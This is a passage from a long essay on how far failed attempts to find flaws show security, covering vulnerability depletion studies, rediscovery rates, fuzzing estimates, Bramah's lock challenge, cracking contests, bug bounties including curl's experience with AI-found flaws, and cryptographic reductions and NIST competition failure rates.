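- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs 100 volunteers, or people to trade bugs with, which is still far less effort than Brian needs.
- One fix may remove many flaws. If half the serious bugs are of one type, a new compiler might eliminate them all.
- The part of the system that security depends on may be small enough for someone to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would build systems this way, because it makes life harder for the developers they want to attract.

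Making flaws harder to find doesn't remove the asymmetry between attackers and defenders. In his 2002 paper, Anderson argued that a large system's failure rate after long testing is roughly *K/t*, where *t* is the testing time and *K* depends on the code's initial quality. If hiding the source code makes every bug ten times harder to find, attackers need ten times as long to find a given bug, but the defenders' past testing has also removed fewer bugs. The two effects cancel out unless one side gets access or tools that the other lacks.

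Researchers can also check Anderson's imagined contest between Paddy and Brian against the rate at which real testers find flaws. Brian removes only about 1% of the bugs each year, so his testers should keep finding them at nearly the same rate for decades. If real testers find fewer and fewer flaws for the same effort, the software probably has far fewer flaws than Anderson assumed, or its easiest flaws are running out.

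### Is the pool emptying?

Security experts have long disagreed about how many undiscovered flaws software contains. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Dan Geer's view that flaws are scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them, and Schneier's view that they are plentiful but unevenly distributed. The paper concludes that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws.

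In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked for evidence that programs have fewer flaws left to find as people report them. For each of 1,391 flaws in the US standards agency's public index, Rescorla worked out when the flaw had first appeared in a released program and how old it was when somebody reported it. If fewer flaws were left, reports should have become rarer as a program aged.

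Four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, showed no significant downward trend in the rate at which flaws were found. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Combining all the data gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, but this exaggerated the depletion, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have produced any five-year-old flaws. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

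In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Schechter suspected that the index was too inaccurate for this purpose because it often missed older versions that had the same flaw. They studied one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers prioritized security and kept a public record of every code change. For each flaw reported between May 1998 and November 2005, they searched old versions of the code by hand to find when the flaw had first appeared.

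Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the version from May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. The decline was slow, as half of the 87 had taken more than two and a half years to be found. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability-growth models, and only one fitted acceptably. It implied that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

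The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla found no trend in noisy data about several products, which doesn't show that there was none. Ozment and Schechter found a trend in better data about one unusually careful project. But neither study could measure how hard people were looking. If half as many people had searched OpenBSD in the second half of the study period, reports would have fallen by about half even if the supply of flaws hadn't shrunk. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that flaw reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill.

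Other evidence suggests that the number of flaws found depends heavily on how much attention software gets. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) analysed a decade of flaws and concluded that factors outside the software influence the rate of discovery much more than its quality does. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes to the browser maker Mozilla's code and to the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had few known flaws until one called Heartbleed made headlines in 2014. By the end of 2016, OpenSSL's developers had found and fixed 91 more.

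*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. The study covered 263 flaws in OpenBSD, 114 of which were found after the earlier study, and 1,630 in Firefox. The researchers concluded that both programs were becoming more secure, although new code was not necessarily better than old code.

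Part of Shi and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks. They counted a program's "residual" flaws on a given date as those already in the code that somebody later found and fixed. A flaw that nobody had found by 2020 therefore doesn't appear in the count for any year. As the date approaches 2020, less time remains to find the flaws, so the count has to fall towards zero even if the program is no safer.

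### When two people find the same flaw

Rediscoveries offer another way to estimate the size of the pool. Searchers who pick flaws at random will often find the same ones if the pool is small, but hardly ever if it is as large as Paddy's.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied *zero-days*, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. They used a private group's data on 207 exploits (working attacks) that the group had developed between 2002 and 2016, and checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. CyberScoop reported that about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile became public within a year, and 40% within 14 years. The average zero-day lasted 6.9 years, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017).

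Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure from flaws reported in products such as Chrome and Android. The first version of their paper, based on more than 4,300 flaws, estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year. A revision three months later lowered the overall figure to 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. In both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

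RAND counted flaws held by professionals who wanted them to stay secret and useful, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported by the people who found them. Reported flaws may be easier to find, or more people may be looking for them with the same tools. The length of the period also matters. If 5.7% of RAND's remaining flaws had become public every year, 56% would have done so after 14 years, but only 40% did. This would be expected if other people find the easy flaws first and the rest last much longer.

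Neither figure suggests that few flaws remain to be found. If all flaws were equally easy to find and everyone searched independently, a rediscovery rate of 12.7% would mean that other people had found about one flaw in eight. The true share is probably lower, because different people tend to find the same easy flaws. RAND's figures also suggest that an attacker with ten secret flaws would still have about nine after a year and about six after 14 years. If rediscoveries are independent, the chance of losing all ten in 14 years is about 1 in 10,000.

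### What a fuzzer has yet to see

Fuzzers generate their own test inputs, so they can provide a complete count of attempts, which public flaw reports lack. Böhme argues that any tool for finding flaws will miss some, just as some fish slip through any net. In 2018 he also proposed estimating what a fuzzer has missed the way ecologists estimate how many species they have yet to see.

Each input counts as an animal, and each path that inputs take through the program counts as a species. Suppose a fuzzer has run *n* inputs, and *f₁* of the paths have turned up exactly once. An estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during wartime codebreaking gives the chance that the next input will follow a new path:

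f₁ / n

It works because any of the *n* inputs could equally well have come last. The last input would have revealed a new path only if no other input had followed the same one, which is true of a fraction f₁/n of the inputs. If a million inputs include 50 that each followed a path no other input did, the next input has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of revealing a new path.

Böhme uses this figure as an upper limit on *residual risk*, the chance that the next input will expose a flaw after a campaign that has found none. The argument is that an input that exposes an undiscovered flaw should also do something the fuzzer hasn't seen before. For a fuzzer that generates every input in the same random way, the rule of three gives a smaller upper limit, 3 in a million. But the Good-Turing estimate also measures how much new behaviour the fuzzer is still finding, which a count of harmless inputs can't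 do.

Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it, so like the burglar at the digit-by-digit keypad, they become more likely to succeed as they go. Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz showed in 2021 that this makes the usual estimates of risk much too low. An engineer who trusts such an estimate might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the risk actually falls to that level.

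Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and first reached a new part of the program 10,000 inputs ago. Twenty paths have turned up exactly once, all of them since then. Dividing 20 by all million inputs gives an f₁/n of 0.002%, while dividing it by the last 10,000 gives 0.2%, which is a hundred times higher. The higher figure is a better guide to what the fuzzer will find next, because the first 990,000 inputs were run before the fuzzer could reach that code.

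Finding each new flaw also soon takes much more computing power. In a study published in 2020, Böhme and Brandon Falk ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, they could find the same flaws in half the time. But to find one more flaw in the same time, they might need to double the number of machines, and double it again for the next.

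This makes it hard to learn much from a recent period without new flaws. Suppose each doubling of total effort turns up one more flaw, and a team has been fuzzing a program for 51 weeks. The 52nd week adds only 2% to the total effort, so the team should expect about 0.03 new flaws. It will almost certainly find none that week, even if the program has an endless number left. To have an even chance of finding another flaw, the team would need about 21 more weeks if finds arrive at regular intervals, or 31 if they arrive at random.

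### Old flaws and new tools

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to decode video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the flaw.

The OpenBSD flaw dates from about the start of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. They estimated that dozens of flaws remained undiscovered, so one such flaw is compatible with their estimate. It is harder to reconcile with a single half-life for all flaws. If every flaw had the 2.5-year half-life that Rescorla got from the combined data, only about 1 in 1,800 would remain undiscovered after 27 years. Flaws evidently differ greatly in how hard they are to find, and a curve fitted to the early finds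 mainly describes the easy ones.

The FFmpeg flaw shows a weakness in counting species. A fuzzer that treats each line of code as a species would have classed the flawed line as familiar after five million visits. But triggering the flaw also required particular values, so an input that did so might not have reached any new code. If so, the estimated chance of reaching new code is not an upper limit on the chance of exposing a flaw.

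Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. Then, in a single release in April 2026, it fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. Shi and colleagues' data averaged about 180 a year, though the counts may not include the same kinds of flaw. Mozilla argued that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. That may prove right, but the jump from 22 to 271 does not yet show that flaws are running out. The evidence would be better if a still more capable model searched the same code and found almost nothing.

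Anderson had noticed the same pattern with human testers. One person may test a program until it seems very reliable, and a second person then quickly finds several more bugs. Bishop and Bloomfield's reasoning shows how much a new tool could matter. Suppose it makes every flaw *c* times easier to trigger per hour of work. The past *T* hours removed flaws at the old rate, but the survivors now show up *c* times as often, so the bound rises to

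cN/(eT)

For the program with 100 flaws and 10,000 hours of testing, a tool 100 times better could change the worst case from one failure every 272 hours to one every 2.7 hours, without any change to the program. If the defenders then test for 10,000 hours with the new tool and fix what they find, the bound returns to at most one failure every 272 hours of work with that tool. Until then, an attacker with the same tool can find flaws in hours that would have taken weeks to find with the old one.

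## What does it mean when nobody claims the prize?

A maker can offer a prize to anyone who breaks its product, and boast if nobody does. The London locksmith Joseph Bramah displayed a padlock in his Piccadilly shop window with a notice offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument that would pick or open it. Nobody claimed the prize for decades, until Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American who had come to London to exhibit a rival firm's lock, opened the padlock in 1851.

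### The lock in the window

Sources disagree about how long the prize went unclaimed. *Bramah's 'Challenge Lock'* dates the challenge to 1790, the Science Museum Group's *Bramah padlock and key* dates the lock to 1801, and a newspaper in 1851 said it was forty years old. Bramah's firm also changed the mechanism in 1817, so the design Hobbs faced had been on show for at most 34 years.

*Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (Hobbs and Dodd, 1853) reprints the three arbitrators' report. They gave Hobbs thirty days to open the Bramah lock, sealed the key away and had the lock fixed in wood so that he could reach only the keyhole and the hasp. He started on 24 July and showed them the open lock on 23 August. Because a dispute interrupted the work, he spent only 51 hours on it, spread over 16 days. The 51 hours exclude his preparation. Bramah's firm complained that he had taken a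 wax impression of the keyhole weeks earlier and made instruments from it.

The decades before that gave little evidence of the lock's security because, in the terms that Littlewood and colleagues used, much time had passed but attackers had spent hardly any effort. Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, reports that the lock had sat in the window so long without anyone trying it that Hobbs's proposal surprised the firm. *Bramah's 'Challenge Lock'* mentions one failed attempt, in 1817.

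Hobbs didn't need a new idea either. Somebody had once advertised a service opening ordinary Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and Price notes that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years before 1851. Trying every combination of positions for the padlock's 18 sliders would have taken many lifetimes, but Hobbs could feel how each slider resisted and set them one by one, as with the digit-by-digit keypad. The false notches the firm introduced in 1817 made the search longer, but the sliders could still be set one at a time.

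Time alone would not have opened the lock. The firm later cited a man who had kept one of its cellar-door locks for twelve months, spent his evenings making instruments to open it, and failed. He probably worked on it for far more than 51 hours.

Bramah's firm paid Hobbs under protest. One of its complaints was that he had screwed apparatus to the surrounding wood, which a burglar could not do to an iron door without somebody noticing. This was a reasonable objection about the threat model, but the firm had not included it in the notice in the window. The firm then improved the lock and put it back with a fresh offer of 200 guineas. The lock stayed there for four months, and Hobbs did not try again. The firm took this as a sign of the lock's strength, while Hobbs said that the lock now contained a trap that would jam it if anything but the true key touched it. The second prize therefore went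 unclaimed partly because the one man known to have the skill declined to compete.

Hobbs's employers, Day and Newell, ran better contests for their own lock. In Boston, two machinists examined it over two afternoons and had ten days in all to win $500, but would forfeit $200 if they damaged it. In St Louis, a locksmith whose own lock Hobbs had picked took the Day and Newell lock apart and then had thirty days to open it. All of them failed. Because they were skilled, had studied the lock and stood to win money, their failures are stronger evidence of security than the unclaimed challenge in Bramah's window. Still, a committee that examined the lock in 1846 found "entire and absolute security" unless someone contrived "methods hitherto unknown or imagined".

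### Why cryptographers distrust contests

A century and a half later, software and encryption firms were making the same kind of offer. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) gave three reasons why an unclaimed prize usually produces no useful data.

A prize can go unclaimed because the contest's terms are unfair to attackers. In the mid-1980s, the inventors of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted file and offered a prize to whoever recovered the text. Nobody won, yet cryptographers went on to break FEAL repeatedly. Analysts normally assume that an attacker knows the algorithm and may have samples of both the original and the encrypted text, and they consider even a partial weakness a valid finding. A contest that provides one file and accepts only a complete solution tests the cipher against a much weaker attacker. Many contests don't even disclose the algorithm. Schneier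 lists several secret designs, some in wide use for years, that were broken within months of becoming public.

Schneier's second objection is that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest may all try the same things, and they may not be competent. Adding up their hours is the same mistake as advertising 10,000 hours of attempted burglary without saying who the burglars were.

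Then there is the money. Schneier assumed that a competent cryptanalyst cost $125 an hour, which makes it easy to convert a prize into working time:

| Prize | Hours it pays for if winning is certain | Hours it pays for with a 10% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 80 | 8 |
| $100,000 | 800 | 80 |
| $1,000,000 | 8,000 | 800 |

The last column is closer to what a contestant faces, since there may be no flaw to find, a rival may win first, or the sponsor may refuse to pay. Schneier reckons that eighty hours is not enough time even to examine the code.

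Schneier allowed for exceptions, such as the public challenges to factor large numbers, where researchers were already interested in the problem. His own team was offering $10,000 for the best analysis of its Twofish cipher, whether or not it broke the cipher. This seems a much better design because it pays for partial progress. Even if the cipher survives, the sponsor learns how far capable people got.

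*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, a mailing list reply, added a fourth objection, that "a breaker is not likely to tell". Someone who breaks a product before its release may earn far more by waiting until customers depend on it.

### Who tried, and who told?

With a hired team, the buyer knows that somebody tried and expects to hear about a success. With a prize, both are in doubt. Let *a* be the chance that a capable attacker makes a serious attempt, *d* the detection power of that attempt, and *r* the chance that a successful attacker claims the prize. If the vault is breakable, the chance that somebody claims is *adr*, and this takes the place of *d* in the earlier formula:

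p′ = p(1 − adr) / (1 − p × adr)

An unclaimed prize also leaves some probability that the vault has already fallen and the attacker is keeping quiet:

p × ad(1 − r) / (1 − p × adr)

The table starts from a 50% chance that the vault is breakable and sets *d* at 0.8 throughout. The other values are only illustrations.

| Situation | *a* | *r* | Probability that the vault is breakable | Probability that somebody has secretly broken it |
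|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired team reports no break | 1 | 1 | 17% | 0% |
| Prize that few capable people notice | 0.05 | 1 | 49% | 0% |
| Prize that attracts some, half of whom would tell | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 11% |
| Prize on a target that everyone wants to break | 1 | 0.1 | 48% | 38% |

Bramah's window resembles the case in the second row. The last row describes a system so valuable that capable attackers are certain to try it and would rather use a break than report it. The two cases look alike to the sponsor.

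Attackers sometimes succeed without reporting it. The flaws that Ablon and Bogart studied stayed secret for almost seven years on average, and a software maker who took the lack of a report as proof that nobody knew of them would have been wrong for all that time.

### When the bounty hunters go quiet

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay for every qualifying flaw. Owners can therefore track discoveries over time, and when few or no new flaws turn up for a while, they may be tempted to conclude that the flaws are running out.

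*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in two browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, or about $1,160 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013). In both programmes, the typical recipient had earned one reward. The curve therefore depends partly on how many new people arrive, although a few regulars may account for a large share of the finds.

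Studies of other programmes had similar results. *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) used public data from the platforms Wooyun, which Penn State described as probably the oldest in China, and HackerOne, an American company that runs bounties for hundreds of organisations. It found that the communities of hunters kept growing, while a considerable number of the organisations on HackerOne received fewer reports over time. Organisations that paid more received more reports. *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (Peters, 2015) describes an earlier finding by members of the same group that a growing community reports a wider variety of flaws. They advised companies to court newcomers as well as reward their best hunters.

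Thomas Maillart and colleagues explained how discoveries in a bug bounty programme can level off while the market grows. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016; journal version 2017), they found that each hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls too quickly for higher rewards to compensate. New hunters find new flaws because they look in different ways, but hunters have good reason to move on to a newly launched programme, where the easy flaws are still there.

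Suppose each hunter who joins a programme reports four flaws in the first month, two in the second, one in the third and none after that. If ten hunters join every month, the programme receives 70 reports a month. Then a rival programme opens and nobody new joins this one. Reports fall to 30 the next month, then to 10, then to none. The discovery curve is now flat, although a newcomer would still find four flaws in the first month.

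An owner who records when each hunter joined can partly distinguish the two explanations. If newcomers used to report four flaws each in their first month and now report one, the easy flaws are probably running out. If they still report four each, the curve has flattened because fewer hunters are joining. The comparison assumes that today's newcomers are as able as earlier ones and try as hard. Bounty data rarely show whether this is true, because platforms record the reports hunters file but not the hours they spend finding nothing.

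Even when many hunters take part, a bounty tests a system only against the attacks they try. Researchers who compared browser flaws found significant differences between the types that outside hunters report, those that the makers' own teams find and those that real attackers exploit. In the earlier notation, hunters draw from *Q* and attackers from *P*, so bounty reports may fall while the flaws that attackers favour remain.

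### Price as a measure of strength

In 2002 Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's strength by the price at which someone offers to sell a way to break it. The maker starts with a low reward and raises it until someone comes forward. As long as nobody does, the reward is a lower bound on what a break costs. Böhme relies on the same idea when he reads an unclaimed bounty as a lower bound on security.

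The proposal is attractive because it gives a buyer the third claim in the brochure, that breaking in costs at least a certain amount, in a unit that lets the buyer compare vaults. It also draws on attackers' knowledge of their own chances, which the maker can't observe directly. But the lower limit holds only under three conditions.

- Skilled people must know about the offer and have time to respond to it. A prize announced on Monday says nothing about a break that takes six months to develop.
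- They must expect to collect. If a hunter has a one-in-ten chance of finding a break first and getting paid, a $50,000 prize justifies $5,000 of work. Silence then suggests, at most, that no break was available for about $5,000.
- No other buyer may offer more. If the vault holds $5 million in diamonds, a burglar who can open it for $20,000 has little interest in a $50,000 prize.

The third condition is hardest to meet for the systems that matter most, because ways to break them are worth the most to other people. Raising the reward helps, but HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concludes that price alone does not control the market for secret flaws. It describes a model by researchers at MIT and Harvard in which paying for better discovery tools drains attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than raising rewards does. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so this finding does not favour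 its main product.

Published prices are a poor substitute for Schechter's rising offer. Mozilla spent about as much on Firefox's flaws as Google did on Chrome's, but for far fewer bounties, so its average payment was more than twice as high. Yet Finifter and colleagues found far more critical flaws in Firefox, and attributed this to a difference in how the two browsers were built. The averages reflect what each company had decided to pay, not how strong its browser was. Nuthan Munaiah and Andrew Meneely compared 703 flaws in 24 products and found only a weak correlation between a flaw's severity score and its bounty.

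### curl without a prize

The program curl transfers data over networks and runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers opened a bug bounty with HackerOne in April 2019 and closed it at the end of January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. People had been submitting many worthless reports written with AI, and the maintainers hoped that removing the money would stop these reports. They briefly moved reporting elsewhere, which *curl security moves again* (2026) called a mistake, and returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying for reports.

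*High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that, without a prize, curl received reports at about twice the rate of 2025, and that the maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% of them as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. This suggests that the prize was not what drew people to look for flaws. *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) notes that by late May curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, was receiving more than one report a day. Almost every reporter now used AI, and the tools had become much better. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

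By Schechter's measure, curl's strength had fallen to zero, because people were now offering its flaws for free. The price had fallen because searching had become easier and many searchers expected other rewards, not because curl had become less secure. The security company Aisle, for example, sells AI-assisted audits, and a published flaw in curl is good advertising. Its engineers found 35 in about a year, more than any other group or individual.

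Schneier's two weeks of expert time now produce far more analysis, which should make a failure to find flaws more informative. An episode in August 2026 shows why it may not. On 24 August Stenberg reported that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had returned an empty list. Within days, Aisle's system had submitted 29 reports, and curl's security team confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* by Fort (2026), who works for Aisle, but curl's team judged the findings. A release in October fixed another 22 vulnerabilities. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) rated one of them high, only the third such rating since 2021.

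The two empty lists were weaker evidence than they seemed. Once maintainers have fixed everything a tool can find, the tool will return an empty list whatever else the code contains. People who search with the same tool will also miss the same flaws, so a hundred of them may find little more than the first did. *High-Quality Chaos* mentions that curl's maintainers often receive very detailed duplicate reports, which is what one would expect if many people put the same question to similar models.

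Nobody can say how many searchers there are. People and AI systems probe curl's code every day, but Stenberg (2026) admits in *A curl audit by Aisle* that "we can't say for sure how many nor who they are".

The count of flaws also depends on what the maintainers agree to call one. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs; three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the project has been raising the standard for its lowest severity level, so it now dismisses some issues that it would once have published. The maintainers have good reason to do this. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that by October they were so overloaded that they moved all but the most serious reports into the open, where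 outsiders could help. But a higher standard lowers the number of confirmed flaws without making the code any safer. Stenberg is also considering leaving the scanning service if its findings remain so trivial, which would reduce the number of reports again.

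## What do cryptographers infer from years of failed attacks?

Cryptographers, like curl's maintainers, can't tell how many people have attacked their work or how hard those people tried, but they learn more from a failed attack in three ways. They state exactly what an attacker must achieve and with what resources. They build many schemes on the same few mathematical problems, so that an attack on one scheme also tests the others. They hold public competitions, whose records show how many schemes stood unbroken for a time before someone broke them.

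### A game with a budget

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages protected by an older version of PKCS#1, a widely used encryption standard. The attacker sends a server many altered versions of a message, notes which ones the server rejects as badly formed, and uses each answer to choose the next version. Testers who only studied intercepted messages would not have found this attack.

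Cryptographers cover such attacks by defining security as a game between an attacker and a referee. The version below is for public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt.

1. The referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker sends the referee encrypted messages of any kind and receives the decryptions, choosing each request in the light of earlier answers.
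3. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and returns the result.
4. The attacker may go on requesting decryptions of anything except that result.
5. The attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted.

Someone who tosses a coin will be right half the time, so the attacker's score, or *advantage*, is

ε = |2 × P(correct guess) − 1|

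An attacker's advantage is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for always being right. A scheme is secure for a budget (t, q, ε) if no attacker who computes for at most *t* steps and makes at most *q* decryption requests has an advantage above ε. Cryptographers call this security against *adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack*. The definition covers every method within the budget, including methods nobody has thought of, so failed attacks can't establish that a scheme meets it. Herley argued the same about security claims in general.

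The standard is strict because an attacker can win without learning the key or reading a whole message. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein lists schemes that failed to meet such definitions. HILA5's designers had claimed security in the full game, but a team that included Bernstein broke it with fewer than 6,000 requests. Giophantus's designers had claimed security only against attackers who can't request decryptions, but even those attackers could tell its encrypted messages apart with an advantage of about 90%, which means they guessed right about 95% of the time.

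Cryptographers usually measure the budget in *bits*. A scheme has 128 bits of security if the best attack takes about 2^128 operations. A computer that performed a billion billion operations a second would need ten trillion years to finish. If an attack only sometimes works, they divide the number of operations by the chance of success. One attack on a scheme called LEDAcrypt took about 2^49 operations but recovered about one key in 2^48, so it counts as an attack that takes about 2^97 operations.

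### Many schemes, one problem

Nobody can try every attack that uses at most 2^128 operations, so cryptographers look for a *security reduction*, a proof that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. The proof describes a solver that takes an instance of the problem, disguises it as a public key and plays the referee's part in the game. If an attacker wins, the solver converts the win into a solution to the problem. So if nobody can solve the problem within a certain number of operations, nobody can break the scheme within a related number.

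Cryptographers call the unproved claim that the problem is hard a *hardness assumption*. In one important problem, *learning with errors*, the solver gets many equations in the same hidden numbers, each with a small random error added, and must find the numbers. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would be enough. Variants of this problem underlie ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The US standards agency NIST adopted both to resist future quantum computers, which could break most older public-key systems.

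Reductions let cryptographers combine the evidence from failed attacks on different schemes built on the same problem. A fast way to solve that problem would usually break every one of the schemes, because each public key is an instance of the problem. A team that fails to break one scheme has therefore also failed to find such a method. This is evidence for the security of the other schemes too, because the reductions show that breaking any of them would mean solving the problem. Suppose ten independent teams each have a 20% chance of finding a weakness if there is one. If each team studies a different problem and fails, a buyer who initially gave each problem a 50% chance of being weak should still give each a 44% chance. If all ten study the same problem and fail, that chance falls to 10%. The drawback of relying on one problem is that if someone does solve it, all the schemes fail together.

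In 2003 Moni Naor asked which hardness assumptions people could test. An assumption is *falsifiable*, in Naor's sense, if anyone can generate random challenges and quickly check answers, and if the challenges can be solved within the budget exactly when the assumption is false. The assumption that factoring is hard is falsifiable because a tester can multiply two large random primes and publish the product, and anyone can check a claimed solution by multiplying. But it is hard to design such a challenge for the assumption that whoever produces a certain output must "know" a certain secret number.

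Falsifiable assumptions allow a graded series of challenges, which reveals more than a single all-or-nothing prize would. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute offered cash for solving small or unusual versions of the McEliece encryption system, each labelled with the bits of work that brute force would take. When the contest closed, the highest label among the solved challenges was 83. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a method, found with the help of AI models, that solved five challenges labelled between 129 and 252, which would have earned $50,000 during the contest. The challenge labelled 252 took about six minutes on a laptop, but the one labelled 129 took four and a half hours on a server. The labels measured the work required by brute force, which no expert would use. The new method works only for particular parameters, and the solved challenges are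 not evidence against the standardised version of McEliece.

### What a loose proof leaves open

A reduction may guarantee much less than it appears to. If the solver in the proof succeeds far less often than the attacker it relies on, or takes much longer, the proof is *loose*. Suppose solving the problem takes 2^128 operations and the proof loses a factor of 2^40. The proof then rules out attacks on the scheme that take fewer than 2^88 operations, but not attacks that take between 2^88 and 2^128.

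Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have long argued that cryptographers read too much into such proofs. Bernstein's cr.yp.to post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) cites their survey of attacks that exploit this kind of gap and adds the example of FrodoKEM, a scheme that had a reputation for caution. Bernstein showed that if people send 2^40 messages to one public key of its smallest version, a large but feasible attack can decrypt one of them. The designers renamed that version and replaced it. The documentation for Kyber, which became ML-KEM, also says that one of the scheme's proofs is loose but doesn't calculate by how much.

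Some proofs apply only to systems much larger than any in use. Supporters of learning with errors often cite a proof that a method for solving random instances would also solve the hardest instances of a related problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to the cr.yp.to blog, nobody has a complete version of this proof for even 10,000 dimensions, while ML-KEM uses at most 1,024.

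A valid proof can also lose its value when attacks weaken the assumption it rests on. In 2012 researchers proved "very strong hardness guarantees" for one variant of learning with errors, assuming that certain problems about highly structured lattices were hard. Later attacks weakened problems of this kind so much that, in Bernstein's view, no expert would now choose them as a foundation.

It is unclear whether having a proof makes a scheme less likely to fail. The cryptographer Ivan Damgård wrote in 2007 that design errors usually lead to attacks that bypass the hard problem, and that a reduction would have ruled out such attacks. Bernstein objects that Damgård offered only anecdotes. A survey of failures among "provably secure" schemes doesn't show whether they fail less often, because it did not count failures among other schemes. Any scheme is provably as secure as itself, so a rule that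 every scheme must have a proof would achieve little on its own.

### How many survivors fell later

Bernstein counted failures in the competition that led to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST published 69 complete submissions in 2017. Bernstein called a submission broken if somebody had publicly shown that defeating its security goal took less work than trying every 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher for bulk encryption. NIST estimated that trying every key would take 2^143 elementary steps, or gates.

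The other rules mostly favoured the submissions. Bernstein considered the smallest key size each team had seriously proposed, which is the easiest to attack. But he ignored software bugs and later revisions, and he counted a scheme as unbroken if it was unclear whether an attack required little enough computation. The results are therefore minimum failure rates as of 1 November 2023.

| Schemes | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
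|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken and chosen for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken but not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

If each of the 28 chosen schemes had an independent 10% chance of failing, ten or more would fail in only about one in 4,000 such competitions. Surviving a round of expert attack was some evidence of security, but not enough to justify 90% confidence.

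The schemes NIST selected did worse than the ones it passed over. Bernstein calculates that if NIST had picked 28 of the 48 at random, the chance of such a bad result would have been below 1%. But that calculation treats the breaks as independent, and a single paper broke four of the ten broken schemes because they relied on similar mathematics. Another attack broke two more, so the ten breaks came from six lines of attack.

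Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes that were also weaker. Being chosen may also have attracted more attackers. If so, the 10% failure rate among the 20 other schemes partly reflects a lack of interest, as did the decades when Bramah's lock went unpicked. Six more breaks among those 20 would make their failure rate higher than that of the chosen schemes.

The competition's rules may also have discouraged quantum attacks. None of the known breaks needed a quantum computer, although the schemes were supposed to resist one. NIST let researchers prove a scheme too weak with either an ordinary or a quantum attack, and for almost every submission the ordinary target was easier to reach. The lack of quantum breaks may mean that few people looked for them.

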